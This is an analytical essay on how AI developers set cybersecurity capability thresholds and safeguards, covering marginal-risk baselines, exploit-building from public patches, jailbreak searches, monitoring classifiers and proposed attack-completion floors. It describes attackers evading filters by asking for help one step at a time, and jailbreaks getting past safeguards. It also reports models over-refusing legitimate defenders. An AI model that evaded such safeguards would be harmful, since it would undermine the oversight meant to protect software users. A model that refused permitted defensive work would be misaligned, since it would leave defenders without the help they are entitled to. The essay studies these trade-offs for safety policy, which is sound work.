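A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on improving cybersecurity. OpenAI similarly wrote in its April 2026 action plan that advanced cyber-capable AI will "almost certainly" become available worldwide.

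Even if that is right, it matters when attackers get the help. Suppose a closed model without safeguards would enable $1.2 billion of extra damage a year, and an open-weight model offers the same help five months later. The closed model is then responsible for about $500 million of damage, which is still a serious loss. The figure would be higher if the closed model also helped others catch up, for instance through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs.

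Defenders can use the delay as well. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models like it became widely available, according to Fasano and colleagues. A developer that released an equivalent model early, on the grounds that others would soon do so, would have given them less time.

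### How small increases add up

Comparing each model only with the latest alternatives can also miss a large cumulative increase in harm. Suppose every new model raises expected harm by 10% over the level existing models already made possible. Each comparison would show only that 10% increase, but after ten releases the harm would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level. If the harm started at $100 million a year, the first model would add $10 million and the tenth about $24 million. A rule that allowed any release adding no more than 10% would permit a more than tenfold increase over 25 releases.

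Competition makes this worse, because each developer can compare its model with its rivals' latest releases. Two companies that take turns releasing slightly better models can each truthfully say they added little, even though together they added a lot. Meta's "uniquely enable" test has the same weakness, since a dangerous ability stops being unique once a second model has it.

The baseline for judging a new model's added harm can move quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that its models' scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A hypothetical new model that scored 80% that December would have beaten November's model by 4 percentage points and August's by 53.

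A fixed baseline avoids this, because ten successive increases of 10% then appear as a rise of 159%. OpenAI uses several fixed baselines. It compares models with the tools of 2021 both when it decides which dangers are new enough to track and in its definition of High for biology. For AI self-improvement, it compares the help a model gives with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024.

But a fixed baseline can't show whether withholding one more model would help. If attackers can already download something equally good, the new release may add no danger, even if the world is far more dangerous than it was in 2021. A fixed baseline measures how much danger AI has added in total, while a moving one measures how much of that danger a particular developer can still prevent.

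OpenAI's policy could weaken protection over time, because a model can be rated High in biology by comparison with 2021 while the marginal-risk clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards that High requires. OpenAI must remain more protective than its rival, but that condition would prevent little if the rival's safeguards were as easy to bypass as those of GLM-5.3. The level of safeguards would then depend almost entirely on OpenAI's judgment that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased, and a series of small adjustments could each pass that test.

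### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The other main reason to think a model below Critical does little net harm is that defenders can use it too. OpenAI argues for broad access to GPT-5.6 because it found that the models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which would let defenders repair software before anyone attacks it.

Sol's failure to build a complete exploit chain on its own is consistent with that finding. But the model's strengths and weaknesses don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, because people on both sides can supply what it lacks. An experienced attacker can turn a flaw into an exploit. Defenders have to check the report, approve a fix and release it, and then every user has to install it.

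Attackers also need only one exploitable flaw, so defenders have to fix them all. Suppose a program has 20 such flaws and its makers have a 90% chance of fixing each one before an attacker can use it. If the chances are independent, the makers will fix all 20 only 12% of the time. At 99% per flaw, they will do so 82% of the time.

Defenders also have advantages, because a fix is permanent, protects everyone who installs it, and leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find. AI could therefore make software much safer in the long run, but still help attackers while organisations catch up.

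### What a rise in known flaws shows

The number of known software vulnerabilities rose steeply in 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls the rise exponential and expects it to take a long time to level off. But the count alone doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining, because that also depends on how many of the flaws are exploited.

Suppose organisations record 50,000 vulnerabilities in one year and 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years. The number of exploited vulnerabilities doubles from 500 to 1,000, even though the share stays the same. If defenders had been finding and fixing many vulnerabilities before attackers could use them, the share should have fallen.

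Defenders could still have benefited even with figures like these, which count flaws rather than victims. Attackers may do less damage with each flaw if users patch sooner. A higher count also doesn't mean that software has become worse, because a newly recorded flaw may have gone unnoticed for years. But the share could rise later, because attackers would have had little time to exploit the most recent discoveries.

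Finding vulnerabilities, including the 10,000 from Project Glasswing, protects nobody until the software's maintainers write fixes and users install them. If maintainers fixed only 200 of every 5,000 reported flaws, the other 4,800 would stay open to any attacker who found them independently.

OpenAI has shifted its emphasis from finding vulnerabilities towards fixing them. In June 2026, its *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools meant to speed up the whole patching process.

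### PHP2Shell and the race to install fixes

In October 2026, people began calling the month "Black October" after a run of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities. One of them, PHP2Shell, concerned PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Lambert says the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise that month, but takes reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people and resources are going into patching.

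A fix to a language like PHP protects a website only once whoever runs the site installs it, which depends mostly on people and budgets. A large company may have staff who can install it within hours, while a small charity may rely on a volunteer.

Releasing a fix can help attackers, because the change to the code shows where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer without a click. The attack worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

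Each version took about $1,000 of computing and at most 48 hours, though Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the research overall. No safeguard interrupted them. Against the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed. In this experiment, the attacker could start from defenders' work on one flaw, and an open-weight model could do the remaining work.

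Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome, but it failed. They caution that better prompts or a stronger model might succeed, and they make no claim about whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. Both browsers now get weekly updates, which still leaves time for an attack that takes two days to build.

### Who gets the benefit

Attackers' speed matters most to organisations that install updates late. Suppose attackers once needed 30 days to turn a published fix into an exploit and now need two. A company that installs the fix within a day is safe in both cases. One that takes two weeks used to be safe and is now exposed for 12 days. One that takes 60 days was exposed for 30 and is now exposed for 58.

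Small organisations benefit when somebody else maintains their software. A clinic whose browser updates itself gets the same browser fixes as a bank. But the clinic may depend on an old server that nobody has time to update, or on equipment whose maker no longer supports it. An attacker can use AI to find flaws in those systems, and the flaws may never be fixed.

OpenAI acknowledges in its action plan that many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run the most advanced cyber models. It later committed $1 billion in subsidised access, along with training and technical help, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. That could help substantially if the money pays for people to install fixes and replace old equipment. Free access to a model that finds more flaws would help much less if an organisation already can't keep up with the known ones.

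Safeguards can hold defenders back too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had found that the leading models often refused their requests. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of Sol. Z.ai also gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 at first, before it released the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A large security company can join a vetting programme more easily than a school's only IT worker, who may not know that one exists.

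Better defence cancels the added harm to an organisation only if it prevents at least as much damage there as new AI-enabled attacks cause. Makers of major software and customers who update quickly have a reasonable chance of meeting that condition. Organisations that patch late or not at all are less likely to, because attackers can now turn published fixes into exploits quickly and cheaply. Total losses across society could therefore fall while these organisations suffer more serious attacks than before.

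## Ways to set thresholds and safeguards so that less harm is left below

A misplaced threshold does little damage if the developer still protects the models below it well. Whether that was true of GPT-5.6 depends on how good the safeguards for its High cybersecurity rating were.

### How well OpenAI guarded GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to refuse prohibited requests and added automated checks. In Sol and Terra, one system monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. For all three models, a fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower one compares them with a list of dangerous kinds of help. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts with a pattern of risky use.

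These safeguards cover more than catastrophes. Only vetted users can have Sol search for vulnerabilities at scale or chain exploits, even for a legitimate purpose. But OpenAI lets anyone use the models for "human-led" security work, such as looking for vulnerabilities in code. There is good reason to permit this, since defenders do it every day. Still, the rule reflects the same idea as the Critical threshold, that the danger lies mainly in what a model does by itself. A skilled attacker who asks for help with one step at a time may look like an ordinary security engineer.

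OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, an attacker could get Sol to solve 10% of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI's fixes, the figure fell to zero. Outside testers at AISI still concluded that the safeguards remained vulnerable to people who kept looking for ways around them.

Protection increased with the next rating. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it reported that Sol had refused 59% of requests and Astra 91.5% in tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help. These figures measure only the models' own refusals, not the checks around them. Part of the improvement came from new training techniques, which OpenAI might have adopted whatever the rating. It had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, even when the rating stayed at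 High.

Safeguards are less certain for models below every threshold. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.2-Codex although the model fell short of the High capability threshold. OpenAI's framework did not require them, so the company could have removed them without breaking a commitment. Anthropic was in a similar position with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that this model did not require ASL-3, a stricter standard that aims to prevent catastrophic misuse and the theft of a model's weights.

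The claim that models below a threshold lack adequate safeguards is therefore only partly true of Sol. Sol had strong safeguards with known weaknesses, and most of those weaknesses would have existed wherever OpenAI had set the Critical threshold. The claim is more convincing for models below the High threshold.

### Treating a model as over the threshold

A developer can apply the stricter safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological and similar weapons for people with basic technical training. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Opus 4 had not technically passed it, but Anthropic could not rule out the possibility.

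Anthropic said it moved early so that it could develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them. It also kept the option of removing or adjusting them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues record that Anthropic was still treating its models as over this threshold as a precaution in April 2026, when it released Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote then that the threshold was too loosely specified for anyone to be confident whether a model passed it, a problem that more testing could not have solved.

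OpenAI decided Astra's rating much faster, confirming it as Critical 25 days after announcing that it could not rule that rating out. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. In August 2026, while the rating was still undecided, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights.

The next generation received the same rating. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it as rating both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra also High in AI self-improvement.

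Later testing supports OpenAI's decision to treat Astra more strictly than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberate way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took over the network in 11 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

A developer can apply safeguards unless it can rule out that a model is dangerous, rather than wait for proof that it is. This mainly protects against weak evidence, because an inconclusive test then leads to more safeguards instead of fewer. How much difference it makes depends on the standard for ruling danger out. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so a strict evaluator would rarely rule anything out on that basis.

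But precaution doesn't change which capabilities the threshold covers. OpenAI was confident that Sol fell short of Critical, so it had no need to consider treating it as Critical. Even if OpenAI had been certain that Sol could help an expert finish an exploit, Sol would not have met the threshold on that basis, because the definition requires the model to work without human intervention.

The approach also makes ratings harder to interpret. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The distinction makes little difference to anyone who might be harmed unless the developer wants to withdraw the protections, since a provisional rating is easier to reverse.

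The other drawback is delay. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. The rating did not cause all of this delay, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Adding levels between the existing ones

A level between High and Critical could cover partial uplift, for example when a model lets a skilled person produce working exploits for hardened software much faster or more often than they could alone. Sol might have reached such a level, but OpenAI did not run the comparison that would show whether it did.

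The main advantage of basing a threshold on a single bottleneck is that a developer would have to count evidence that a model gets people past that bottleneck towards stricter safeguards, even if other obstacles remain. When a threshold describes a whole act, one missing step is enough to put a model below it, however well the model does everything else.

A threshold set below full automation needs a measurable result, such as how long a task takes or how often a person has to correct the model. Suppose an exploit specialist normally needs 20 working days to turn a type of flaw into a reliable exploit. A developer could promise to restrict that kind of help to vetted users once a model cut the time to ten days, and to tighten its internal security once a model cut it to five. A model that cut the time to 11 days would still trigger neither safeguard, but the largest gain possible without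 triggering one would be far smaller than under a threshold that applies only when the model can do the job alone.

Anterola and colleagues propose cybersecurity levels that range from helping with multi-step operations, through finding vulnerabilities autonomously, to breaking into hardened targets without help. They would also track finding flaws separately from developing exploits, because models improve at these at different rates. For example, a system of AI agents called TitanCA found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. Anterola and colleagues count this as reaching the level for autonomous discovery, but not the one for intrusion into hardened targets. Those discoveries alone would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires working exploits.

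More levels mean more testing, and the most informative tests involve people. OpenAI released new leading models in April, July, September and November 2026. A one-day exercise like the one Yu and colleagues ran with 40 participants could fit between two launches. An eight-week laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would take up most of the interval, and the results would still need to be analysed. A developer could run slower trials on every second or third model and use quicker tests in between, but a large jump in ability might go unmeasured for months.

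A new level also helps only if the developer does something different when a model reaches it. If the developer can only turn one set of safeguards on or off, three levels will work no better than one. Each level adds another definition to argue about, and "much faster" could cause as much disagreement as "hardened" unless the developer attaches a number to it.

### Leaving a safety margin

A developer can keep its threshold and act before a model reaches it, instead of writing new levels. Engineers similarly design a bridge for more weight than they expect it to carry. The margin has to cover errors in the test, improvements that users make to the model after release, and the time it takes to build safeguards.

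Developers already do some preparation before their models reach a threshold. Anthropic began work on ASL-3 when its newest model did not need it. OpenAI has started preparing for models that reach its Critical threshold in biology, and has written four scenarios involving new biological threats and six test tasks based on them. In early tests, its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts testers used in attempting those tasks. This preparation shortens the delay if a later model reaches Critical, but it does not commit OpenAI to treating any model below Critical as if it had reached that threshold.

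With a formal margin, a developer would act before a model reaches a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests compares a model's predictions with laboratory results. Its indicator for Critical is a correlation of 0.600, and Sol reached 0.529. With a margin of 15%, OpenAI would act at 0.510, which Sol exceeded. Sol would still have been far below the other two indicators for Critical, so OpenAI would also have had to decide whether one early warning out of three was enough.

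It is hard to choose a margin when models improve quickly. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag puzzles rose by 49 percentage points between August and November 2025, or about 16 points a month. At that rate, a ten-point margin would have lasted less than three weeks, which is little time to build and test a new safeguard.

Sol's cyber rating depended on whether it could produce a complete exploit, so there was no score to subtract a margin from. OpenAI could still have defined a margin, for instance by counting a model as over the threshold if it produced a controlled exploit primitive in hardened software, or if it came within two steps of finishing a simulated attack. Sol did both, so either rule would probably have put it over the threshold.

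A margin lowers the threshold, but some harm remains possible below the new one. A margin also doesn't help with abilities that the test doesn't measure. If a benchmark doesn't test how well a model works with an expert, lowering the threshold will catch models that do well on the benchmark but may miss one that is excellent at assisting experts.

### Restricting a model without a formal threshold

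Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it finished Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and no cyber protocol in its policy applied to the model. It still limited access to selected organisations. Anterola and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's release that month of GPT-5.5, which was worse at completing simulated attacks. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, which triggered safeguards it had committed to in advance, and published the test results behind the rating.

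They present the contrast as an argument for common thresholds. It also shows that a company without a threshold can be stricter than one that has it, since Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview than OpenAI, which had the threshold but made GPT-5.5 widely available. Anthropic could respond to everything it knew about its model without first deciding whether the evidence fitted a definition written a year earlier. That freedom is particularly useful for partial uplift, which existing definitions describe badly.

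But outsiders can't predict or check a decision like this. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its policy on cyber risks. The next company in that position might have more debt, a rival about to launch, or less concern about attackers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends early commitments partly for this reason.

Developers who rely on discretion also tend to focus on the most impressive model. Restricting Mythos Preview may have prevented worse attacks, but it did nothing about the weaker Claude models that attackers were already using.

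Limiting access to Mythos Preview also held back some defenders. Organisations in Project Glasswing could use it to search their own software for flaws, while everyone else had to wait for those organisations to report flaws or for a similar model to become available.

### Limiting expected harm

A capability threshold gives a model the same rating whether its developer keeps it inside the company or lets anyone download it. A limit on expected harm can take account of who has access. Anterola and colleagues start from their estimate of the harm a model would add if anyone could use it through the developer's servers. They then multiply that figure by an exposure factor *s* for the actual release conditions:

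added harm under the chosen conditions = *s* × added harm with public access

Public access has an *s* of 1. Vetted access should have a lower value, and internal use the lowest. Open weights can have a value above 1, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards and build it into their own tools.

The limit on added harm determines how much exposure is acceptable. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the paper's central estimate of added harm with public access is $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access. For a limit of $500 million, the figure is 0.74%.

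Their estimate for safety filters is nowhere near that. They assume filters would reduce the $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion, an exposure of 58%. On their figures, only internal use clearly stays within the limit, though vetted access might also do so if identity checks, monitoring and account security worked well enough.

The percentages depend on the harm estimate, which is uncertain by a factor of ten because the cost of cybercrime is. Exposure of about 7.4% would meet the $1 billion limit at the low end of that range, but only about 0.74% would at the high end. The exposure factors are also guesses. To replace them with measurements, an auditor would need to know how often false identities pass the checks, how often jailbreaks succeed, how many accounts criminals steal, and how easily people with access can resell it. Much of that information may not be public.

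Even so, the approach covers partial uplift, as Google DeepMind's outcome threshold does, and rewards developers for safeguards that work. A company that halved exposure could offer a model twice as dangerous without adding harm, whereas under a capability threshold, halving exposure would not change the model's rating.

A limit on the harm each model may add explicitly allows some harm. If the limit is $1 billion a year for each model, ten models could together add $10 billion in harm a year. A limit for the whole industry would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among competing companies, and no regulator currently has that job.

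### A common floor based on a simulated attack

Because the harm figures are so uncertain, Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum threshold that does not depend on them. Every company would have to add safeguards once a model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, within 100 million tokens. Evaluators would fix the supporting software and the number of attempts in advance. Companies could set stricter thresholds, but not weaker ones.

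A single completion would be enough to meet the floor. The reasoning is that no model had managed one before 2026, so the first success marks a real change in ability and is easier to defend as a threshold than an arbitrary rate such as 5%. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met the floor, so OpenAI and Anthropic would both have had to respond. GPT-5.6 Sol would also have met it.

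They wanted to avoid a rule that depended on one noisy result. They therefore state it in terms of a confidence interval, and a model meets the floor if the lower end of the interval for its success rate is above zero. But this adds no protection. With the method they use, the lower end is zero only when there are no successes at all. After one success in *n* attempts, the lower end of a 95% interval is

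1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

which is about 0.25% for ten attempts. That is above zero, so a single lucky run still meets the rule.

A model with a true success rate of 1% has nearly a 10% chance of completing at least one of ten attempts. A model with a rate of 5% has a 40% chance, which rises to 64% with 20 attempts and falls to 23% with five. Two equally capable models could easily fall on different sides of the floor, and a company that chose its own number of attempts would have a reason to choose a low number.

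Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 5% would solve the problem of lucky runs. But a model would then need three successes in ten attempts to reach the floor, and GPT-5.5 had only two. For a safety rule, it may be better to err toward reacting to one success, because a model does not get through a 32-step attack by pure accident, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. The rule is defensible as a deliberately sensitive trigger, but the confidence interval makes it look statistically cautious when it is not.

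The floor would quickly have applied to models well behind the leaders. If the test conditions matched the proposal's, Kimi K3's single completion in July 2026 would have been enough to trigger it. That case would have been harder to handle because the developer was about to release the weights, and withholding them might have been the only reliable response.

The help that remains below the floor is the kind that is hardest to detect in an autonomous test. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, for example, the agent failed when it worked alone, but many more people reached the internal networks with its help than without it. A floor that counts only complete attacks could exclude such a model. Such a floor has the same weakness as the Critical threshold, although at a much lower level of ability.

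Nobody could currently enforce the floor either. California's SB 53 penalizes developers for violating their own frameworks, but not for ignoring an industry-wide standard. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 could eventually make the floor enforceable.

### What lower thresholds cost

A low threshold does little to distinguish between models. In cybersecurity, even OpenAI's existing thresholds now give every model in a generation the same rating. All three GPT-5.6 models were rated High, and both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical. The contents of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card list cybersecurity tests for Critical but no longer any specifically for High. A cybersecurity threshold below High would now apply to every new frontier model OpenAI releases.

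Broad wording has the same effect. In April 2026, Anthropic's upper biological threshold covered models that could "significantly help" people make especially destructive weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this threshold if it was read literally, but thought that reading poorly matched the risks its policy was meant to address. Anthropic was unwilling to treat every model that met the old wording as an extreme danger, and it narrowed the threshold in May 2026.

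Mistakes by the safeguards disrupt legitimate users' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections could slow or stop defensive security work, long-running tasks, and even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Users of GPT-5.6 can send a blocked request to a less capable model. This helps with simple tasks but not with those that need the stronger model.

Errors of this kind are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 security conversations is malicious, and a filter catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch 80 malicious ones and interrupt about 10,000 innocent ones, or 125 for each attacker caught. That many interruptions may be reasonable for a model that could help to disable a power grid, but they are harder to justify for a weaker model that would save an attacker only an afternoon's work.

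Safeguards also use computing power and skilled staff. When outside customers use Astra, OpenAI monitors all of its tool use for unauthorised actions, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". Specialists who spend a week studying a borderline model can't spend that week looking for flaws in the safeguards on a much more dangerous one. If lower thresholds doubled the number of full reviews without adding staff, each review would get half the time.

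These objections are strong when the strictest controls are applied to weaker models, but much weaker when a low threshold triggers less demanding measures. A developer could respond to modest partial uplift by keeping better records of suspicious accounts, running a trial with skilled users, or publishing what it found. It can also inconvenience fewer people by restricting some accounts more than others. Astra, for instance, refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

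### Why some harm remains below any threshold

If help with attacks increases gradually as models improve, models just below any threshold will be almost as useful to attackers as those just above it. Lowering the threshold reduces the harm possible below it, but to eliminate that harm, a developer would have to set the threshold at the point where a model first gives any attacker any advantage. A good translation tool or code editor might already be past that point.

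Strong safeguards above a threshold can leave the models just below it as the most harmful ones in use. In an invented example, a model without safeguards causes $100 million of harm a year for each point it scores on a test. One developer sets a single threshold at 80 points, where safeguards prevent 90% of the harm. Another developer uses the same threshold but adds a lower one at 40 points, where lighter safeguards prevent half.

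| Score | Harm with no safeguards | One threshold, at 80 | Two thresholds, at 40 and 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | $3.9 billion | $3.9 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 60 | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 79 | $7.9 billion | $7.9 billion | $3.95 billion |
| 80 | $8.0 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |

With one threshold, the model that scores 79 does almost ten times as much harm as the one that scores 80. Adding a lower threshold with lighter safeguards cuts the worst remaining harm roughly in half, even though those safeguards are far from perfect and the upper threshold stays the same. Lowering the strict threshold to 40 would also limit the worst case to about $3.9 billion, but developers would then have to apply the strictest controls to every model that scores from 40 to 79.

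Real harm may not rise so smoothly. If a model's ability to finish an attack alone suddenly lets thousands of unskilled people attempt one, a strict threshold naturally belongs just before that jump. OpenAI's Critical level is an attempt to find that point. Skilled attackers get increasing help from a model like Sol well before then, which is why the safeguards at High matter so much.

For Sol, a lower Critical threshold would mainly have brought tighter security during development and more cautious access at launch. Better detection of attackers who ask for help one step at a time would have reduced the same harm without changing the rating. But it would also have wrongly flagged more security engineers, who ask for the same things, so OpenAI would still have had to decide how many of them to inconvenience for each attacker it stopped.
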